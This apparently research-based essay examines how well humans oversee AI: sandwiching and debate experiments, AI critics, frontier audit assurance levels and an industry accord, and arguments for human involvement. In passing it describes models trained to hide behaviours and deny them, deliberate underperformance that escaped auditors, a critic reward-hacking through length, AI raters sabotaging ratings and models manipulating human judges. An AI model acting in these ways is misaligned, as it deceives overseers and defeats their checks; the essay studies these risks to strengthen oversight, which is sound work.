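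The most worrying result is that participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. This was still true in a later wave, when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any statement in the AI's answer, even though an answer can contain many true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion.

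### Why the first result looked better

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching data. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model, and each further message was associated with about 7% lower odds of success. This seems to fit a simple strategy, in which people answer a question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says, better than it fits careful questioning that exposes the model's mistakes.

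The evidence for this is indirect. People probably ask more about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern, and Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern for the stories. But the simple strategy would work, and it is easy to see why it wouldn't last. Let *k* be the share of questions that people know for certain, and *m* the model's accuracy on those questions. The team then beats the model by:

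*k* × (1 − *m*)

If people know the answers to 40% of the questions and the model gets 75% of those right, the team gains 10 percentage points over the model alone. If a newer model gets 98% of them right, the gain falls to 0.8 points, even though people know as much as before and use the model just as sensibly.

All of these models are old. The sandwiching experiment used one from 2022, and Recchia and colleagues used OpenAI models from 2023. A current model would make far fewer errors on the same questions. It would also contradict itself less, which would remove the clue that most often helped people in the first study. But it might give better explanations or express uncertainty more often, so the net effect on oversight is hard to predict.

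### Help from AI critics

A model that looks for faults should encourage less deference than one that defends its answer. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that they would know where the bugs were.

The critic found many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote much more complete reviews than those who worked alone.

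The human-critic teams reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than the critic did alone, but their reviews were no more complete. Removing false criticism helps because it saves time and could keep training from punishing good code. But contractors deleted comments more readily than they added new ones, and deleting comments can't reveal a bug that the critic missed. If a critic shares a blind spot with the model it is checking, this kind of teamwork will usually fail to correct it.

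McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers that a first reviewer had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than flawless. Second reviewers who checked "flawless" answers without criticism gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and some contractors may have believed false criticism. Still, the results suggest that critics can direct people to errors they would otherwise miss.

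### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side would tend to win even when the judge knew much less than either debater.

Early results on debate were mixed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), debaters argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. Judges did better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested AI judges and found that when the debaters had no hidden information, debate was not consistently better than having the judge answer directly. So some of debate's early success may have come from debaters quoting evidence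 the judge lacked.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer. Many studies assign the adviser's answer at random, so it is right only half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical of them. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

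The near-zero change with an adviser reflects a familiar pattern in which people gain from correct advice and lose from wrong advice. By our calculation from Rahman and colleagues' results for each type of session, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to an adviser that was right 75% of the time, they would score about 72%, slightly more than the debate group. Someone who simply accepted that adviser's answers would score 75%. Debate did better in this study partly because it was compared with an adviser too unreliable to be worth consulting.

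The newer *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. Its 507 participants judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half started, by design, with a false belief about the topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, individuals were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. A single adviser didn't help. The best result, 65.3%, came from small groups whose members voted separately, with confident votes given more weight. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy further.

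These are improvements for people who started with a false belief, but guessing would score 50%. Five other AI models, asked about the same statements without debate, were right between 85% and 93% of the time. Opus 4.5 would probably have done at least as well, so people could have scored far higher by accepting its own answers. The study is good evidence that debate can correct false beliefs, but it doesn't show that people can use debate to catch a strong model's mistakes.

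*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison, though all its judges were AIs. The adviser argued for its own answer to a coding or logic problem, and in the debate version a critic then said whether it agreed. Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. An overseer needs this kind of change, which raises q0 without lowering q1.

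The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic. One critique provided nearly all the benefit, so longer debates may not be worthwhile for judging a single answer.

Debate also made training more robust in the mathematics experiment. When a second copy of the model criticized each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues report a best accuracy of 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But they had to limit each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the solution was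 right. People might be easier or harder to exploit this way, and nobody has run the experiment with human judges.

### Experts who only rule answers out

Some questions need knowledge from several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking each expert only whether an option in their own field is wrong. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but may be sure it isn't heart disease.

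These partial answers are enough to estimate how often a model is right. Suppose each question has *K* options, and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. If the model is right, the expert never rules out its answer. If it is wrong, the expert does so with probability 1/(*K* − 1). So if experts rule out the model's answer on a share *s* of questions:

model accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × *s*

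With four options and an *s* of 10%, the model's accuracy is 70%. This estimate is noisier than one based on fully known answers, and in this example it takes nearly four times as many questions to be as precise.

The method in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* suits human oversight because experts never have to weigh an AI's argument about a subject they don't understand. It also catches some individual errors, a third of them in the four-option example. But the experts must be right about what they rule out, and the method is designed for multiple-choice questions. It is hard to see how to list the options when the question is whether an agent's thousand-line change to a program contains sabotage.

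### Is judging easier than answering?

Supporters of scalable oversight can reply that a judge doesn't need to know the answer. McAleese and colleagues observe that people can usually evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they could produce it. Someone who would not have found a bug alone may understand it as soon as a critic points to the line. In the fact-checking study, showing people quoted evidence without a verdict made them more accurate overall.

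The mathematics experiment gives this reply some support. The judge could solve only about 67% of the problems itself, yet a model trained on the verdicts it reached with debate solved 75%. The model already had some of that ability before training, but the judge must have told good solutions from bad ones often enough to bring it out.

Judging an answer isn't always easier than producing one. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sinha and others in which language models often failed to show what was wrong with a subtly incorrect program, even when they could write a correct one. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' own study had web access, 20 minutes and a specific answer to check, but they still became more confident in wrong answers.

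The disagreement is about whether a hard question can be reduced to something the judge can check without trusting the AI. A quotation or a failed test can often serve this purpose. Contradictions gave people in the first study something similar to check, since noticing one takes no knowledge of law. But a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceptive may never contradict itself.

### Beating deference

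Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare an oversight method with simply accepting the model's own answer. This is a harder standard than beating unaided people or an adviser that is right half the time. These are the results for the methods that researchers have compared in this way:

| | People alone | Accepting the AI's answer | People with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bowman and colleagues, exam questions** | 57% | 66% | 75% |
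| **Bowman and colleagues, timed reading** | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| **Recchia and colleagues, questioning the model** | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| **Recchia and colleagues, web research** | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| **Jain and colleagues, routing with quoted evidence** | 81% | 88% | 91% |

The last row is the most encouraging for Google DeepMind's plan to rely on human-AI teams. But the system still used the AI's verdict for sentences that people never checked, and about three-quarters of its remaining errors were in those sentences. If developers used these verdicts to train a model with the same blind spots, they would reward the mistakes it already tended to make.

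A method whose verdicts will train a model should therefore both beat deference and raise q0 above what people achieve on their own, without lowering q1 by as much or more. Researchers could report both figures from data they already collect, as long as they record the model's answer to each question.

The improvement also has to last as models become more capable. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues tested four kinds of oversight, including debate and a search for hidden backdoors in code. Elasky and colleagues report that success rates fell in all four as the overseen system became stronger relative to its overseer. Khan and colleagues' experiments offer some hope for debate. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. However, the questions did not get harder as persuasiveness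 increased, and people will want to use stronger models on harder questions.

A developer could test this by trying a method on increasingly capable models while keeping the judges the same, with questions hard enough that each model still makes mistakes. Someone has to know the answers to those questions, so as models overtake the experts, sandwiching will work only where a computer can check the answer or where researchers have planted the error.

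## What follows for audits of frontier AI systems?

A frontier AI audit gives outsiders access to a company's documents, staff and models, but very little evidence shows how often audit teams recognize the faults in what they examine. Current plans describe the access auditors should have in much more detail than how well they should perform.

### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of AI, unintended AI behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each risk, the auditor would hold the company to its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

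They think an audit should cover the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an *abstraction error*. For example, an auditor might confirm that a company's main chatbot is well controlled without seeing an internal research model with wider permissions. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool after the audit, or protect its public product well but leave the underlying model easy to steal.

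To avoid such errors, auditors need access to several versions of each model, including versions without safety filters, and to records of training, computing power, incidents and decisions. Companies reasonably fear leaks, so auditors might do some of this work on company premises or on monitored devices. But companies shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because they could then train their models to pass them.

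Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
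| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months | Some access to model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years | Full access to models, training data and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
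| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year, given some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if significant investment began soon. AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, is meant to work even if a well-resourced company tries to cheat. This could matter if the United States and China ever need to verify an agreement on AI safety.

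These levels depend mainly on the auditor's time, access and methods. An AAL-1 report might say that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. To judge this result, a reader would also need to know how likely the auditor was to find such evidence if the system did have this ability.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to hire external auditors when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether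 the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. They may also start with little to audit against, since the deadline for hiring them is a month earlier than the deadline for the minimum standards.

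The reported terms don't set a level of access or assurance, so a three-week test of one model and a multi-year investigation of the whole company could both satisfy the promise to hire an auditor. Each company also chooses its own auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues say has caused recurring problems in other industries. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

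Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and withdraw their accreditation if necessary, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who will audit the AI auditors. This is a fair question, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a company that sells AI assurance.

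### Where an audit depends on someone noticing

Some audit checks need little insight. An auditor can rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the audited model is the one customers use, or compare records of the computing power used with the company's list of training runs. A large discrepancy between the records and the list would suggest an undisclosed model, even to an auditor who had no reason to suspect one.

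Other checks resemble the tasks on which people did badly in experiments. An auditor reading an agent's transcripts has to recognize sabotage, and one reading a company's safety argument has to see which step is missing. At AAL-1, the auditor also starts from the company's account and largely accepts it without checking. This could anchor the auditor's judgement, as seeing an AI's answer first anchors a reviewer's.

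Experiments with ordinary reviewers are only a partial guide to how well auditors will do. Auditors are specialists who have weeks or months to look for problems, while most people in the experiments had minutes and little expertise. We expect auditors to do better, but how much better is mostly unknown.

*Auditing games*, in which researchers give a model a hidden flaw and ask a team to find it, provide some direct evidence. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective. In the other, teams that could only prompt the models and read their replies could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming. The first result is encouraging, but with four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

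### Auditors with AI agents

Auditors will increasingly use AI because there are too many possible inputs for people to test. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied how this changes the auditor's work. They built a system called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC) and tried it with 71 students, most of whom had never done *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its faults).

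The students tested an AI shopping assistant, looking for failures such as unsafe recommendations or invented product details. Each spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes working with three AI agents, and about half worked with the agents first. A scenario generator suggested messages that might make the assistant fail. After the conversation, a detector flagged possible failures and assigned each a category and risk level. A report generator then drafted the findings. The students could change or reject anything the agents produced.

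With the agents' help, the average success rate of the students' attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. In total, 51 of 310 attempts succeeded with help, compared with 11 of 248 without it. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no successes either way. Students also tried more kinds of attack with the agents, an average of 3.3 instead of 2.5.

The suggestions were most useful to students who had no ideas of their own. Of those who commented, 24 said the generator led them to attacks they might not have thought of, while ten said their own were more creative or effective. Some noticed they had begun to imitate its style. Such imitation could narrow an audit if every auditor used the same generator, although in this study the students as a group tried every type of attack with or without it.

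The students were much less active in judging and reporting what they found. The detector flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts. The students recorded the same category as the detector in 264 of those, and also the same severity in 222. They submitted 150 of the 160 draft reports unchanged. One student said they "didn't spend much time actually thinking about it" when working with the AI.

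These habits make the headline result harder to interpret, because an attack counted as successful if the student said it was. The detector may have helped students notice real failures, or it may have led them to call harmless replies failures. Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time in assisted sessions and 4.4% in unassisted sessions. Students may have learned to write better attacks from the generator's examples, but the detector may also have affected how they judged the replies. Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI help, which would separate these explanations.

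However, the students didn't accept everything the detector reported. It reported 275 failures, but they counted only 51 attempts as successful, so in at least 224 cases they must have disagreed with it about whether the attack had worked. They seem to have kept its labels while rejecting its main conclusion. Without an independent check, there is no way to tell who was right. If the students were right, more than four-fifths of the detector's flags were false alarms, which fits some students' complaints that it flagged too much. If the detector was right, the students dismissed most of the failures it had found.

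The detector may also have shared some of the shopping assistant's blind spots, because both ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

### An AI investigator with different tools

In AuditBench, no people take part in the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each examination, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

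The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with only an ordinary chat window. The best tools used a second model to write many varied test inputs, and raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques were no better than chat alone.

Tools that examine or alter a model's internal workings were less useful. On average, they helped with one of the easier groups of models but not with the harder ones. A tool meant to make models more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the models often reported problems they didn't have and the investigator followed these false leads. On the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

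Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the tools, the investigator never used it. In others, a tool's output distracted it from questions that would have worked. It also sometimes misread the evidence it had. For example, one model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the investigator took it for a tendency to please the user.

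A human auditor could fail in the same ways, which is a warning for any plan that relies mainly on deeper access to improve audits. The exact success rates matter less. The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better. Behaviours that researchers deliberately train into a model may also be easier to find than ones that emerge by accident. And since every model had a hidden behaviour, the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that had none.

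### Outside experts at Anthropic

The closest thing to a frontier audit in practice is the work of METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered the risks from AI agents that these companies use internally.

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that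 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review shows that outside experts can find serious weaknesses in a company's safety case, including some that the public evidence would not reveal. It is weaker evidence that they could find a hidden fault in a model, because a careful reader can spot a gap in a written argument, but a model's concealed behaviour may leave no trace in the documents. The review also does not show how many weaknesses METR missed.

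### What standards could require

The most useful requirement would be to measure how often an audit team catches serious faults and how often it raises false alarms. These figures determine what a clean report is worth. Let *p* be the chance, before the audit, that a company has a serious fault. Let *d* be the team's catch rate and *f* its false-alarm rate. After a clean report, the chance that the fault exists is:

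*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

If *p* and *f* are both 10%, the results are:

| Catch rate | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 10% | 10% |
| **30%** | 8% | 25% |
| **80%** | 2.4% | 47% |

A team that catches 10% of faults and raises false alarms 10% of the time provides no information. At a catch rate of 30%, a clean report barely lowers the probability of a fault. An adverse report is more informative, but even at a catch rate of 80% it is wrong about half the time, so someone would have to investigate before acting on it.

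To measure these rates, a standards body could give teams a mix of sound cases and cases with planted faults. It couldn't use full audits, because they take months and few teams could complete even 20. Twenty cases with planted faults would still give only a rough estimate. If a team found 14 of the 20 faults, its estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. Smaller exercises, such as examining one model or one set of records, would be more practical. The standards body would need a steady supply of new cases, because it couldn't retest a team on a case once the team had learned the answer.

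Brundage and colleagues' recommendations on audit quality come close to this but don't include it. They suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits. Both are worthwhile, but two auditors can agree because they missed the same fault. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues also suggest having people attack the verification methods to see whether they hold up, which is closer to measuring a catch rate.

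Standards could also require auditors to record their own judgement before they see an AI's findings. In HAAC, the detector gave its verdict first and most students kept its labels. Judging first takes time and only partly protects people from bad AI advice, so auditors might reserve it for a random sample of cases and for the most serious risks.

In a related proposal, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should set their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. This prevents auditors from changing the criteria to suit the findings, but not from adopting an AI's reading of a transcript. That risk will matter more if companies and auditors follow Brundage and colleagues' advice to automate audit procedures wherever feasible. Park and colleagues suggest that the record should show which parts an agent produced and what the auditor changed. The four practitioners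 they interviewed also wanted to be able to repeat a successful attack after the developer had fixed the problem.

Several independent audit teams would catch more than one, but the gain depends on whether they miss different things. If each team misses a share *m* of faults and the correlation between their misses is φ, then two teams both miss:

*m*² + φ × *m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose two teams each catch 60% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 84%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.60, which is what Shi and colleagues found between the errors of the two AI models they compared, together they catch only 70%. Two teams that rely on the same AI detector might easily have misses this correlated. A second team also adds false alarms.

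Brundage and colleagues call for several independently selected teams "with no shared dependencies" only at AAL-4. The accord requires one external auditor. At the lower levels, a second team using different AI tools could examine only the areas where a missed fault would do the most damage, which would be cheaper than using several full teams.

The last requirement would be an AI-only baseline, in which an AI system works alone on the same test cases. In a November 2026 study, human auditors with AI help did not reliably distinguish corrupted records of AI safety research from sound ones, and the best models alone probably did better. If an audit team can't outperform the AI it uses, its human members aren't improving detection on that kind of task, and their time might be better spent conducting interviews or deciding what to examine.

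An AI-only baseline is easy to run, because researchers can rerun an AI investigator as often as they like, as AuditBench does. Neither the accord's reported terms nor the recommendations by Brundage and colleagues on audit quality include such a baseline. A fair comparison would count false alarms as well as correct detections, and would use an AI investigator from a different developer than the audited model's, to reduce the chance of shared blind spots.

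### Access, deterrence and disclosure

Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor can be useful without being good at spotting hidden faults. An auditor who would never recognize a subtle act of sabotage can still discover that the company has no process for detecting sabotage. Brundage and colleagues say that if the company withholds the relevant records without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

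The prospect of an audit may also keep companies honest. Suppose a company would gain *G* by hiding a problem and lose *L* if an auditor found it. Hiding the problem doesn't pay if:

*d* × *L* > *G*

A team that catches only 30% of concealed problems is enough of a deterrent if the loss, *L*, is more than about 3.3 times the gain. This is a good argument for audits backed by penalties, but the accord has no legal force, so *L* would be mostly damage to the company's reputation, and only if the finding became public. Deterrence also works only on problems the company knows about, which excludes hidden behaviour that emerged in training without anyone there noticing.

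Disclosure may help even when the company is acting in good faith. In a review published in March, METR (2026) assessed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the company to update the public report to match it. Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish a summary of each audit, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. The reported terms of the accord require reports to the board but don't mention the public.

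These benefits are a good reason to begin audits before anyone has measured the auditors' catch rates. They don't justify a general statement that a company's models are safe, because the value of that statement depends on how likely the auditors were to find a problem if there was one. Until audit teams have been tested, their reports could state what they examined, what the company refused to show them and which specific claims they confirmed.

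## Is there a case for human oversight that does not rest on accuracy?

The case for human oversight that does not rest on accuracy mostly supports people who set rules, audit samples or can stop a system, not a person who approves every output. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine reasons why lawmakers might want a person involved, and several have little to do with accuracy. For example, a person can explain a decision to someone it affects, or slow down a system that acts too fast. Jain and colleagues write that if AI alone keeps outperforming human-AI teams, there is "little rationale for retaining humans in most decision-making loops", which would be true if people were there only to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers rarely say why they want a person involved, which makes it impossible to tell whether that person is doing the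 job.

### People as the source of human values

Jain and colleagues argue that on questions about human preferences, people are more accurate than AI by definition. If nobody would endorse an action even after careful thought, the action doesn't fit human values, whatever a model predicts. Values also change, so a model that learned them well could still become outdated.

This doesn't make people reliable judges of particular cases. Someone who is rushed or badly informed can misjudge what their own values imply, and nobody is automatically an authority on another person's values. Shi and colleagues, for example, asked raters which of two AI replies a user had preferred, a question on which the user was the authority.

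The argument therefore depends on asking people carefully. Suppose a group is writing a constitution, a set of principles for a model to follow. The group could debate a series of questions, and an AI could turn the answers into a draft. The AI could then show how it would act on the draft in different situations. The group would correct the draft, and the AI could point out corrections that contradict each other.

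One objection is that better procedures won't make people consistent. Their conclusions depend on how someone frames the arguments and on what they happen to have read, and it isn't clear which of those conclusions is accurate. Some people would also say that the snap judgements a careful procedure filters out are part of what they value. On this view, an AI should learn a version of human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement. If it could also predict what a human committee would say about any proposal, it could act on the prediction without convening the committee. This might be safer, because an AI could manipulate a real committee.

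The AI's predictions can only be checked against people's actual answers. Suppose a developer compares the predictions with a real committee's verdicts on 300 randomly chosen questions and finds no disagreements. The developer can then be 95% confident that the two would disagree on less than about 1% of such questions, and the committee could meet much less often. But the test provides little evidence about new kinds of questions, which is where Jain and colleagues think AI most needs to consult people. An AI that recognized the test might also behave differently afterwards.

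Being able to predict a decision also doesn't give an AI the right to make it. A perfect election forecast wouldn't entitle the predicted winner to take office without a vote. If a rule is legitimate because people agreed to it, predicting that they would agree can't replace their agreement. This argument applies to the main principles a model follows, but barely to the thousands of small judgements it makes under them.

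The values argument therefore supports having people write the rules and check a sample of cases to see whether the AI applies them as intended. It gives little reason for a person to review every output. It also doesn't apply to the many oversight questions that aren't about values, such as whether a program contains a backdoor.

### A check that fails differently

An AI overseer may have the same flaws as the system it watches. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors were more alike than a person's errors and a model's. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research suggesting that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

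An AI overseer might also be untrustworthy. Jain and colleagues worry that AI raters could learn to sabotage the ratings. People can do that too, but institutions have long experience guarding against dishonest people. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) adds that AI may help write the monitors and logging systems that later oversee AI. A dishonest model could then attack those systems.

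For these reasons, a less accurate check can be worth more than its score suggests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes a way to measure this, which amounts to:

ρ = miss rate on the AI's own errors / miss rate on errors planted independently of the AI

If ρ is 1, the checker catches this AI's errors as well as it catches anyone else's. If ρ is above 1, the checker and the AI share blind spots.

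Suppose an AI checker misses 20% of planted errors and a person misses 40%. If the AI checker misses the system's real errors three times as often as planted ones (ρ = 3), while the person misses both equally often (ρ = 1), the AI checker will miss 60% of the real errors and the person 40%. If their misses are unrelated, using both would reduce the share missed to 24%. Adding a second AI checker with the same blind spots as the first would help very little.

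Independence has no value without some skill, since a coin toss also has a ρ of 1. The advantage people get from knowing things a model does not know also shrinks as models improve, as Recchia and colleagues warned.

The person also has to stay independent, which is difficult when an AI is helping them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. This fits the drop in corrections that Shi and colleagues found when committees saw Sonnet's suggestions. A human checker should therefore form a judgment before seeing the AI's, using evidence that the AI did not select or write. This may not be enough if a model is trying to influence the checker. According to the review of DeepMind's safety case, the company's own tests showed that models could sway human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without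 detection.

An independent check doesn't have to be human, though. Program analysers, mathematical proofs and models built in different ways can provide some independence for the kinds of error they cover. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted software flaws, plus 18 real ones that nobody had known about. People also share blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a classic experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

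This argument supports a human auditor who examines a sample of cases independently, because examining every case this way would mean repeating most of the AI's work. The auditor is most useful for errors that no other tool covers, or when every AI involved in the checking might be compromised.

### Someone to answer for the decision

People may want a person involved in decisions about their lives even if an AI would decide more accurately. European law gives them a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention.

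Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of this argument. In the strong version, having a person decide is respectful in itself, because a purely automated decision reduces someone to their data. In the weak version, respect depends on what the decision-maker does, such as listening to the circumstances of the person affected or giving reasons that person can challenge. The weak version is easier to defend, because it is hard to see how a reviewer who approves a decision without reading it shows anyone respect.

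One of their examples is MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. It sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often didn't check. If they didn't respond, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Even when a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. Adding a reviewer was therefore not nearly enough. The people accused also needed a notice they would see and someone with the power to hear their side.

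Making a person answerable for an automated system can also be unfair to them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame when a system fails, despite having little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, news reports blamed operators who had shut off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a critical tank, and the operators relied instead on another reading that was misleading. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case in the US Navy. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy charged its captain with homicide. A confusing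 navigation system had contributed to the crash, and the Navy later spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version for other ships.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognize the pedestrian correctly, and its self-driving mode had disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. But coverage soon turned to the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE (2023) reported.

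The driver was partly to blame, because she neglected a duty that she could have performed better. Federal investigators found that she had been watching television on her phone, according to Riess and Sottile in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. But the company that designed the job was also to blame for making safety depend on her attention, because people are poor at watching a machine for long periods and then taking over in seconds.

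Crootof and colleagues say it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer who has a few seconds to approve each of an agent's actions doesn't meet that standard. Green similarly criticises agencies that shift blame to front-line staff. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating people for failures they often can't control, and *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

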